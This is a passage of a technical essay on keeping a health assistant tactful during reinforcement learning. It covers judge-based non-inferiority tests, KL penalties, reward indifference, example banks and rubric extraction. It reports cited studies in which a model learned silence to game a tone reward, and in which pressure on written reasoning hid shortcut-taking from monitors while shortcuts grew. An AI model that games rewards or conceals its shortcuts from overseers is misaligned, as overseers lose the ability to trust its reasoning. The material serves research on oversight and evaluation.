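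A language model could judge many more pairs than people can, but its errors may favour one policy. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct the limit. Say that the judge "flags" a pair when it considers the trained policy's reply the less tactful one. Let TPR be the share of pairs it flags when that is true, and FPR the share it flags when it isn't. If the developer will accept a true share of less tactful replies up to α, the corresponding limit on flagged pairs is

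FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Suppose α is 55% and the judge favors the trained policy's style, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. The correct limit on the share of pairs the judge flags as less tactful is then 43%. A developer who left the limit at 55% would accept a policy that was less tactful in up to 75% of pairs.

Feng and colleagues estimate the two rates from a small set of human labels, then tighten the limit to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A less accurate judge requires more labels. If a judge grades 10,000 pairs and is equally likely to err in either direction, by their formula the developer needs about 160 human-labelled pairs when the judge is wrong 5% of the time, 390 at 10% and 1,340 at 20%. In the last case, testing without the judge would need only 620 human-labelled pairs. Feng and colleagues also prove that, in general, their method is better than direct human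 testing only when the judge is good enough. The calculation treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for tact.

Even a well-run test measures only how often a reply is less tactful, not how much less. A policy that is slightly kinder in 95% of its replies and cruel in the other 5% would pass easily, so the developer also needs to look for rare, severe failures. Small losses can accumulate if the developer compares each new version only with the one before. If each version has a true win rate of 45% against its predecessor, the fifth would win only about 27% of comparisons with the original, assuming that the odds multiply. Comparing every version with the original policy prevents this.

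The test also cannot guide training, because it provides no reward for individual replies. The developer uses it to decide whether to accept a finished version of the policy.

### Keeping the whole policy near its starting point

A KL penalty acts during training and doesn't require measuring tact. It penalizes any change from the reference policy, including changes in qualities that nobody has listed. It is a loose version of the constraint in Proposition 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the robot leaves omitted attributes exactly as they were.

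How loose it is follows from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For any quality on a scale from 0 to 1,

change in average quality ≤ √(KL ÷ 2),

where KL covers whole replies and uses natural logarithms (its unit is then the nat). This holds even if nobody can measure the quality. But to guarantee that average tact changes by no more than 0.1, the developer has to keep KL below 0.02. At a KL of 2, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Simply picking the highest-scoring of four replies already produces a KL of about 0.64, so training that achieves much will usually exceed the range in which the guarantee is useful.

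A small change in probabilities can greatly change how tactful a reply is, because tact may depend on a few words. Suppose the reference policy volunteers survival rates in 1 of every 100 replies. A policy that always volunteers them can have a KL of only 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Over a reply of 400 word fragments, this averages about 0.012 per fragment, equivalent to raising each fragment's probability by about 1%. Most of the KL comes from the few words that introduce the subject, because once a reply has begun "About nine in ten women", the reference policy would probably have finished the sentence in much the same way.

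Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed something like this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained a language model to play a teacher in written conversations. The untrained model wrote the student's replies, and the reward was higher when those replies had a more positive tone. They imposed a strict KL limit of 10 or 20 nats on the whole conversation instead of a penalty. With the limit at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently a safer way to gain reward than talking. The policy used much of its KL allowance to establish the silence and very little to continue it. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained teacher better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% with the 10-nat policy.

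When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the limit, silence was at least as frequent, and with a limit of 20 nats it was more frequent. They conclude that developers should watch total KL instead of KL per word fragment. They also argue that a model trained to imitate people gives some probability to simple behaviour that those people would never show, because it can't rule the behaviour out. Reinforcement learning can then make that behaviour much more likely with only a small increase in KL. One example might be a health assistant that answers everything with a curt "Please ask your doctor".

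It is possible to calculate how much a preference in the reward still matters under the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), which is about image models, gives the formula. At the best policy for a KL-penalised reward, the relative probability of two outputs is

(their relative probability under the reference policy) × exp(difference in reward ÷ β).

If a blunt reply and a gentle one start out equally probable, only the reward determines which becomes more probable. Suppose the blunt one scores 0.1 more because it contains an extra fact. That reply then becomes 2.7 times as probable as the gentle one when β is 0.1, and 7.4 times when β is 0.05.

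Raising β reduces this effect but also limits what the policy can learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strong penalty holds the policy back unless the reference policy is already good, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the strong penalty protected appropriateness largely by keeping the policy from changing. In *ODIN* (2024), a larger penalty likewise stopped answers from growing too long but made them win fewer comparisons.

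The penalty seems to do the most harm when the policy has to learn something really new. *CARE-RFT* (2026) points out that the penalty grows without limit as a word's probability under the reference policy approaches zero, which discourages unfamiliar lines of reasoning. In its experiments, the penalty preserved factual accuracy but reduced gains in mathematics. In *APO* (2025), the penalty made models that handle images worse at the reasoning tasks they trained on but better at general tests. The harm isn't always large. When *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from a small model's GRPO training, average accuracy in mathematics rose only from 53.4% to 54.0%.

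Developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several systems that did well without it and two that improved substantially with it. But reasoning models are usually trained on a reward that is hard to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), for example, gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. The success of these models without the penalty is therefore little reason to drop it for a health assistant whose reward comes from a judge.

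*Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty can come to dominate during long training, so that the policy almost stops changing. It therefore replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent copy of the trained one. For tact, this has the same flaw as comparing each version only with its predecessor, because any tact already lost is also missing from the new reference. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalizes making rare outputs common much more heavily. For the policy that always volunteers survival rates, χ² is 99, compared with a KL of 4.6. In that paper's experiments, χ² often prevented reward hacking better than KL, but it still doesn't measure whether a change is tactful.

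### Making the reward indifferent

A developer may suspect that the reward is increasing or decreasing tact, for instance because the reward model scores long answers higher. If the reward did not depend on length, that pressure would disappear.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train reward models to ignore irrelevant features without listing them. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to ordinary preference data. For the first kind, a language model identifies qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind, neutral augmentations, are pairs that the reward model should score equally.

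The simplest neutral pair would be two answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. The researchers tried to create such pairs by paraphrasing an answer, or by rewriting the worse of two answers to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. But a rewrite meant to change only style often changes content too. Removing "I'm sorry, that's hard news" from a reply makes it shorter but also less tactful, so labelling the two versions a tie would teach the reward model that tact doesn't matter.

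Crome therefore mainly uses a cleverer kind of pair. It takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Suppose a long answer and a short one about biopsies both appear under a question about baking bread. Neither is any use, so the label is a tie, and the reward model learns that length alone deserves no credit. For a tie, the training loss is

−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

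where d is the difference between the two rewards and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the log-sigmoid reward. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when d is 0. It rises to 1.13 when one answer scores 2 points more than the other.

On RewardBench, Crome was more accurate on average than RRM, an earlier method for reducing such biases, in all six combinations of base model and reward-model type. It gained 6 to 12 points on safety questions and 1 to 10 on reasoning. But it was 0.8 to 2.2 points worse on ordinary chat in five of the six. Every version with neutral pairs did better than one without them. The unrelated-question pairs gave the best average on RewardBench, while the matched rewrites did best on a test that alters answers without changing their meaning.

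These ties could also weaken the reward for tact. A gentle and a blunt answer about a biopsy are equally useless to someone asking how to bake bread, so the tie teaches the reward model that gentle wording earns no reward by itself. That is harmless if other pairs show that gentleness matters when a patient is frightened. If the language model leaves tact off its list of important qualities, only the original preference data can show this. The small losses on chat are consistent with this problem but don't prove it.

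Length control is a more direct approach for one known feature. Suppose scores rise by an average of 0.002 for each extra word. The developer can adjust every score to a standard length of 150 words. A 200-word reply that scored 0.80 then gets 0.70, and a 150-word reply that scored 0.74 keeps its score and wins. AlpacaEval's length-corrected results use a similar idea to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. The adjustment may remove some deserved credit, because longer replies are sometimes better. *ODIN* also tested a simple length penalty, whose size the developer has to choose. If the penalty is too large, the reward favours short replies and penalises an added sentence of reassurance.

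Even with perfect indifference to tact, the drift can be large. Suppose the reference policy writes these four replies equally often, and the reward measures only accuracy. The last column gives their shares under the best policy for that reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.1:

| Accuracy (the reward) | Tact | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 26% |
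| 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 25% | 1% |

Average tact falls from 0.65 to 0.54, although the reward contains no term for tact, because the policy's more accurate replies happened to be its blunter ones. For small changes to the policy, the shift in average tact is proportional to the covariance between tact and reward among the policy's replies to the same prompt. If the covariance is zero, average tact doesn't change at first, and if it is positive, average tact rises.

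A developer can estimate the covariance between reward and tact before training by sampling several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and asking people which are more tactful. If the highest-scoring replies tend to be blunter, indifference to tact isn't enough. Random grading errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, so it suits a quality that people can judge only roughly. But the covariance may change as the policy changes, in which case the developer has to repeat the check.

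### Leaving the quality out and watching it

The developer can also record a tact score throughout training without using it in the reward. This avoids training the policy directly to exploit the score's mistakes, though it doesn't make the score more accurate. A score too unreliable to train on may still show that something has gone wrong.

An analysis by Google shows what can happen when training acts on something that developers also watch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on this reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

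During the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, though the comparison involves only two runs.

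The same could happen with tact. Suppose the health assistant's reasoning includes the sentence "She sounds frightened, but survival rates would make the answer more complete." A developer who penalised such sentences might remove them from the reasoning and still find survival rates in the replies. It would be better to leave the reasoning alone and use it to find out what in the reward encourages the assistant to include survival rates.

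Training on accuracy can inflate a tact score even when that score is kept out of the reward, if the judges of accuracy and tact share a bias. The developer should therefore monitor tact with a different model from the one that judges accuracy, or preferably with people. Choosing among many saved versions of the policy by their tact scores also favours versions that the judge happens to overrate. If ten versions are each just bad enough that they should fail a non-inferiority test, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The developer should therefore test the final version on comparisons that weren't used to choose it.

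Monitoring protects tact only if the developer also acts on the results. A reasonable routine is to have a cheap judge score each saved version, have people compare 155 pairs when the score moves unexpectedly, and run the full 620-pair test before release. If the policy fails, the developer can return to an earlier version, raise the KL penalty or change the reward. The pairs in which graders preferred the reference policy's reply are the best guide to which of these to try. For example, if most of the losing replies contain unrequested statistics, the accuracy score probably rewards them.

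## How should examples be collected while no measure exists?

A developer who has people compare replies before each release soon has hundreds of judged replies. If the developer also records what the graders saw and why they chose as they did, these replies can form an example bank that someone may later use to build a score for tact. Skipping the examples and just writing down what tact requires may not work, because people often don't know their own criteria until they have graded some outputs.

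### Why criteria written first go wrong

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks of a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, then writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

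Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Nearly all of them worked on a model that listed the well-known people and organisations mentioned in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria; five of the nine did both. Two participants first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs if most of the items were proper nouns.

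Grading first helped but didn't end the drift. One participant who had started from criteria said the tool should "enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". Another twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, so a person's grades can look consistent while their standard changes. Participants could also agree on a criterion's wording but interpret it differently. Two wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether and the other meant it should list "Nike" without the symbol.

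The study was small and the sessions were short, so some of the drift may come from people learning an unfamiliar task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep arriving and the criteria never fully settle.

Later evidence mostly supports this, with some limits. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for items such as essays and CVs. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually, but several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this isn't independent confirmation. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks with a university team building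 a chatbot to advise teachers. The developers first wrote criteria based on online guides to good practice, and found them too generic. Teaching experts then made the criteria more specific, but made only minor edits after seeing the chatbot's outputs, partly because they couldn't immediately see how a change would affect the judge's scores. It is therefore hard to tell whether their standards were stable or just awkward to revise.

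*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's labels change when they label the same texts again. Twenty-five people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. On average they kept 65% of their labels. They kept 75% for showing disappointment, which is easy to point to in a text, but only 41% for "liking", which is vaguer and probably closer to tact. Some of this must be inconsistency, but the changes were also partly systematic. People used "liking" a quarter less often the second time, and often replaced it with a more specific label. A language model given 30 labelled examples also predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better when the examples had the later labels rather than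 the earlier ones.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) suggests that criteria don't always drift. In the study, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between their first and second ratings of overall quality was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect, but the importance they gave to originality, clarity and other criteria didn't detectably change. These researchers had received a fixed list of eight criteria, whereas EvalGen's users were still choosing theirs. Criteria therefore probably drift most at the start, when a developer would be writing a checklist for tact.

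### What one entry should hold

Here is a complete entry for the health assistant:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "What does 'atypical cells' mean in my biopsy report? I see my doctor on Thursday." |
| Output | "Atypical cells look different from normal cells under a microscope. That isn't the same as cancer, but some kinds need further tests. Try not to worry. Your doctor can tell you on Thursday which kind you have." |
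| Model version | Version 14, 3 March |
| How chosen | Random sample of March replies |
| Nurse's verdict | Tactful. "She's really asking if it's cancer, and she finds out in the second sentence. 'Try not to worry' is kind." |
| Surgeon's verdict | Tactful. "Clear and calm. I'd drop 'Try not to worry', because she hasn't said she is." |
| Former patient's verdict | Not tactful. "People told me not to worry when they wanted me to stop asking." |
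| Edited version | The same reply without "Try not to worry." The surgeon and the former patient prefer it. The nurse prefers the original. |
| Outcome | Went to her follow-up appointment in June (added later, with her consent) |
| Use | Testing only |

The recorded prompt should include all the information the assistant had, because a reply that suits someone with an appointment on Thursday may not suit someone with a six-week wait. Recording the model version lets the developer check later whether a fault still occurs. Each grader should decide before seeing the others' judgments.

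Large public datasets already contain some of these fields. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five independent verdicts on each pair of responses, and every verdict includes a reason of one or two sentences. For the related *HelpSteer3* (2025), some annotators wrote feedback on a response and others edited the response based on that feedback.

The reasons people give for their choices can be incomplete. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of the written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything like flattery, although earlier research had found that both strongly influence people's choices. Editing the reply to remove what someone objected to helps to check their stated reason. The former patient objected to four words and preferred the reply without them, so those words were probably the problem. If she had still disliked the edited reply, something she hadn't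 mentioned would have been bothering her.

### Which outputs to collect

Suppose the assistant writes 100,000 replies in a month and users can complain about any of them:

| | Replies | Share of replies | Users who complain | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested survival figures | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| Condescension | 4,000 | 4% | 1% | 40 | 20% |
| Neither fault | 95,000 | 95% | 0.06% | 60 | 30% |

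In a bank built from complaints, 70% of the replies would have one of the two faults, when the true figure is 5%. Survival figures would also seem two and a half times as common as condescension, when they are actually a quarter as common. The complaints are still informative, since the higher complaint rate for survival figures suggests that they upset people more. The developer could also calculate the true number of condescending replies by dividing the 40 complaints about condescension by its 1% complaint rate, but finding that rate requires a random sample.

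If 4% of replies are condescending, a random sample of 500 would contain about 20 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 1.7 points. But if only one reply in 2,000 blames the patient for her illness, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains no such reply. To find rare faults like this, the developer should look through flagged replies, such as those that drew complaints, scored low with a cheap judge, or contain words like "should have". Every entry needs a note of how it was chosen, so that nobody later counts flagged replies as random ones.

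Graders also tend to overlook rare faults. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students did no better. In a field experiment with 290 people, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Mixed in with these were practice images on which people received feedback. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. A developer could similarly mix in some replies written to be obviously tactless, tell graders afterwards whether they caught each one, and leave these replies out of any count.

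The developer needs near-miss pairs, which differ by a few words but receive different verdicts, to locate the line between tactful and tactless. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced this idea for testing language models, using small edits by experts that change the correct answer. The edits have to vary, because a model can go wrong if it trains on edits that change only some of the relevant features, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains. If every edit in the bank removes a survival figure, a reward model trained on it may learn to detect numbers rather than condescension.

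### What disagreement can tell the developer

Graders may disagree because one of them made a mistake, the case is unclear, or they want different things. A developer who stores only the majority verdict can't later tell a 2–1 split from a unanimous verdict.

Mistakes are probably the least common cause of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged which response in each pair was better. They disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers judged that over 75% of these disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Reward models trained on such data often favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed.

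Missing information can make a case unclear. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of health cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the prompt was clear but medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%. If graders disagree about a reply because they can't tell whether the woman is frightened, the developer can write two versions of her message, one frightened and one matter-of-fact, and have people grade the reply to each.

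The developer can look for mistakes by showing graders the same entry some weeks later without their earlier verdict. A grader who reverses the verdict and can't explain the first one probably made a mistake. But the scientists and the annotators of social influence often changed their minds, so a reversal alone doesn't prove carelessness.

If the graders still disagree after both checks, they probably value different things. The nurse finds "Try not to worry" comforting, while the former patient finds it dismissive. More detailed instructions could force them to give the same verdict, but patients would still disagree. The developer has to decide which patients the assistant should suit, or have it adapt to what each patient seems to want.

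Graders may also differ in strictness. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four people looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items, and the number they found ranged from 7 to 42. Keeping each grader's verdicts separate lets a developer notice a grader who fails nearly everything.

### Cases as precedents

People who disagree about a principle may still agree about a case. The nurse and the former patient might never settle whether reassurance is tactful, but both might reject a reply that gives survival figures to a woman who has ten minutes before she collects her children. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this approach to the common law, in which courts decide particular disputes and broader rules develop from those decisions.

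Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build a collection of such cases:

1. The developer gathers real questions. For legal advice, the researchers collected 33, many of them from an online forum.
2. Experts name the details on which a good response depends. Twenty legal experts did this in six workshops. For a question from a mobile games company, one such detail was whether any of its users were children.
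3. A language model writes new versions of each question by varying one detail at a time.
4. Members of the public correct the new versions and rate how appropriate and how harmful five kinds of response would be, from a refusal to a specific answer.

An AI system could then consult the judged cases as precedents when answering a new question. The researchers warn that cases make weak precedents if they are ambiguous or if nobody has a firm view about them. The paper describes the process and gives examples, but doesn't test whether precedents improve a model's answers.

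For tact, nurses might say that the right reply depends on how soon the patient will see a doctor and whether she has asked about her prognosis. Varying those details would produce cases that a random sample might take months to supply. The five kinds of response are too coarse for judging tact, though, because the reply is a specific answer with or without "Try not to worry", so graders need to see full replies. Invented cases also can't show how often a fault occurs in real use.

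### Outcomes that arrive late

It may take three months to find out whether a patient went to her follow-up appointment. That is too late for GRPO, but the developer can still add the outcome to the entry in an example bank. If patients who received replies the graders called tactful are more likely to attend, that is some evidence that the graders' verdicts are meaningful.

Attendance is weak evidence, because it also depends on a patient's health, work and distance from the clinic. A fairer test is to assign patients at random to one of two versions of the assistant. Even then, small effects are hard to detect. If 80% of patients attend after using one version and 83% after using the other, the developer needs about 2,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The developer will never learn some outcomes and should record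 these as missing, because a patient who moved to another clinic may not have skipped her appointment.

### What training should do meanwhile

Tact should stay out of the reward until a sound score for it exists. Training can continue to reward accuracy, preferably without giving credit for facts nobody asked for, while people compare each new version with the reference policy. Faults that a judge can check reliably, such as unrequested survival figures, can become gates immediately. The developer could also train the policy to imitate edited replies that every grader approved. This carries less risk of reward hacking than training on a tact score, because it doesn't push the policy toward ever higher scores.

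However, the developer must keep part of the bank out of all training, whether of the policy, a judge or a reward model. Suppose a judge picks the more tactful reply in 70% of pairs it has never seen, but memorised the answers to 60% of the bank during training. It will be right on 60% + 40% × 0.7 = 88% of the whole bank, and the developer will greatly overestimate how well it judges new pairs. Putting entries into a judge's instructions as examples inflates its score in the same way.

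The developer should divide the bank into training and test parts by case. If the reply with "Try not to worry" is in the training part and the edited version is in the test part, the judge will be tested on nearly the same text it was trained on. A developer who uses the test part to choose among several judges should also hold some entries back for a final check, as when choosing among saved versions of the policy.

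### Do the examples go stale?

Because the policy will change, a collection of last year's replies may contain faults the policy no longer has and lack the ones it has learned since. Shankar and colleagues warn that people may have to grade again, or even rethink their criteria, whenever the outputs change.

Some parts of an entry stay useful longer than others. Patients will keep asking about biopsy reports, so each new version of the assistant can answer the stored prompts, and graders can judge the new replies. Verdicts on old near-miss pairs also remain useful, since the former patient's dislike of "Try not to worry" doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The developer should still add a new random sample of replies for every major version, because only current replies show how common a fault is now.

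Developers also need old entries to tell whether the assistant or the graders have changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen used the scientists' first ratings to tune a system that suggests research ideas. In the second round, its ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points. Correcting for that rise left no improvement, although the study was too small to rule one out. To avoid mistaking a change in the graders for progress, a developer could mix 30 old replies into every round of grading.

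Graders' standards may shift because the assistant improves. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites a 2018 study by Levari and colleagues, who found that when members of a category become rare, people start to include cases they would previously have left out. As tactless replies become rare, graders might start calling mildly brisk ones tactless, and the assistant would seem not to have improved. In Epping's results, however, people missed a larger share of the faults as faults became rarer. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger for tact, but having graders judge the old replies again would show it.

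### The cost of waiting

While the developer collects examples, the assistant described above keeps writing 4,000 condescending replies a month. Grading takes comparatively little time. If three people each spend three minutes on each of 500 replies, they spend 75 hours in total.

Finding suitable graders and material can be harder. The team in Szymanski and colleagues' study wanted to record real consultations between teachers and advisers, but gave up because this might have discouraged teachers from coming. The team then paid 18 experts to advise a simulated teacher in writing, which produced over 130 conversations. That was too few for training, so the developers had a model generate 1,000 more, which they didn't have time to check directly before using. Experts later found grading whole conversations so tedious that the developers took over much of it.

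Waiting therefore makes sense only for the parts of tact that nobody can yet check. If the random sample shows that the same condescending phrase appears in half of the 4,000 replies, the developer can tell the assistant this week to avoid it, and keep collecting examples of the parts that can't be checked yet.

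## When do collected examples amount to a measure?

Suppose the health assistant's developer now has an example bank of 600 replies, each with three graders' verdicts on whether it was tactful and their reasons. Training also needs scores for replies that nobody has graded. The developer can get these by having a model write criteria that explain the verdicts, by refining such criteria on the best replies, by showing a judge some of the examples, or by training a reward model on them. Each method produces a number, but that number measures tact only if it agrees with people on new replies, does so for the right reason, and still agrees with them after training pushes it up.

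### Criteria that explain the verdicts

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave an early method for recovering criteria from choices that people have already made:

1. A language model reads one pair of answers at a time, along with the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
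3. It keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours one of the answers or isn't relevant.
5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs or don't help to reproduce the human choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

The researchers extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. On ordinary preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, because it already shared most of those preferences. In a more informative test, the researchers reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when it followed the extracted principles. With 324 pairs instead of 65, agreement was 61%, so a small bank of examples may be enough for this method.

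The 10% rule is a problem for tact. If only 4% of replies are condescending, a principle against condescension could fail the rule no matter how well it matches the graders' judgments. The developer would have to lower the limit or add flagged replies to the sample.

Criteria drawn from old replies can also miss faults that the policy learns later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore look for new criteria during training. For each prompt, a model compares eight pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the starting model or the policy one step earlier. The model lists differences that the existing checklist doesn't cover, turns them into weighted items and merges duplicates. About eight new items then join the human-written ones before the judge calculates the reward.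 The researchers prove that the error in each update is at most proportional to the total weight of the items the checklist still lacks.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,500 everyday prompts with about 15,500 human-written items. With those items alone, it won 46.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Adding items drawn from comparisons with the previous step's policy raised the win rate to 55.0%, while adding items drawn from single responses raised it only to 48.1%. After correction for length, the gain from adding the comparison items shrank to 2.4 points (28.0% to 30.4%), so much of the original gain probably came from longer answers.

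The extracting model finds differences between the two responses in a pair and selects the ones to treat as important without a label showing which response is better, so it could easily reward an extra sentence of sympathy that patients dislike. A developer with an example bank can give the model the graders' verdicts and reasons with each pair.

### Refining criteria on the best replies

A checklist that separates good replies from terrible ones may be useless for training, because a trained policy soon stops writing terrible ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Chasing the Tail* that if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 draws 63% of its responses from the tenth that the reward ranks highest. Scoring mistakes in that tenth therefore do far more damage than mistakes lower down.

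In their method, GPT-4.1 first writes a checklist from the prompt alone. A pool of responses from strong models is scored against the checklist, GPT-4.1 compares the top two and revises the checklist to tell them apart, and the cycle repeats. In one medical example, two answers about a dangerous infection behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20. The revised checklist included a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

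Zhang's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 medical prompts. It scored 30.0% on HealthBench with the initial checklists and 35.1% after four rounds of revision on varied, high-quality responses. The checklists themselves improved less. On pairs of good responses, they picked the one that GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3% of the time before revision and at most 49.2% after it. (Ties counted as errors, so these figures aren't comparable with a coin toss.)

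This method will probably help less with tact, for two reasons. First, GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and also judged both the win rates and these pairs, so only the HealthBench result is evidence that the answers improved by a standard other than GPT-4.1's. Second, only 0.5% of the revisions to the medical checklists concerned tone or the quality of communication. A developer could steer the revisions towards tact by choosing pairs in which both replies are tactful but graders prefer one, such as the biopsy reply with and without "Try not to worry".

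### Showing a judge examples or training a reward model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared these routes directly. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned to write short stories, and a copy of the same model served as its judge. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, played the expert whose gradings are expensive. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100. The table shows how much of that gain the policy achieved when it trained on the small judge instead:

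| What the small judge received | Expert gradings used, relative to direct training | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's instructions only | A few, to decide when to stop | 8% |
| A checklist based on the expert's gradings | 1/50 | Up to 35% |
| Two graded examples for each prompt | About 1/30 | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's written gradings | 1/20 | About 80% |
| The same with more data | 1/3 | 100% |

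Showing the judge the same few examples for every prompt hardly worked. The policy learned to exploit that judge faster than it did a judge with a checklist, and choosing examples on which the judge had been wrong or inconsistent didn't help.

The written reasons helped more than the scores. When the judge was trained on scores alone, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even though this judge received as much data as the one that recovered the whole gain. A judge trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one trained on both. This is a strong argument for recording graders' reasons in an example bank. However, the "expert" was a language model, and people's reasons are usually shorter and less consistent.

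The results for a stronger policy were similar but less favourable to checklists. When Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write research plans, a checklist recovered about 35% of the gain, no better than the unaided judge's 39%. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the expert gradings.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a small reward model on 1,000 paragraphs edited by professional writers, so that it preferred each edited version to the original. On a benchmark of writing quality, it picked the better text 74.3% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was 40.9% without examples and 54.3% with five, and more examples did not improve it. In *LitBench* (2025), a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories agreed with people 78% of the time, more often than language models without that training.

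A reward model may learn the wrong thing if its examples come from a writer other than the model being trained. Zhang's team trained one reward model on pairs of medical answers from the policy's own starting model, and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much better model. The policy trained with the second reward model scored lower on HealthBench (28.0% against 30.4%). The team suspects that the reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's better answers. The bank should therefore consist mainly of the assistant's own replies.

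With 600 replies, the developer should probably start with criteria. A reward model is worth trying once there are around a thousand expert-edited pairs, and it may need several thousand gradings to stay reliable through much training.

### Agreement beyond chance

Whichever route the developer takes, the obvious first test is to count how often the score and a trusted grader agree. When a fault is rare, that count can mislead badly. Suppose a judge and an expert each check 100 replies for condescension:

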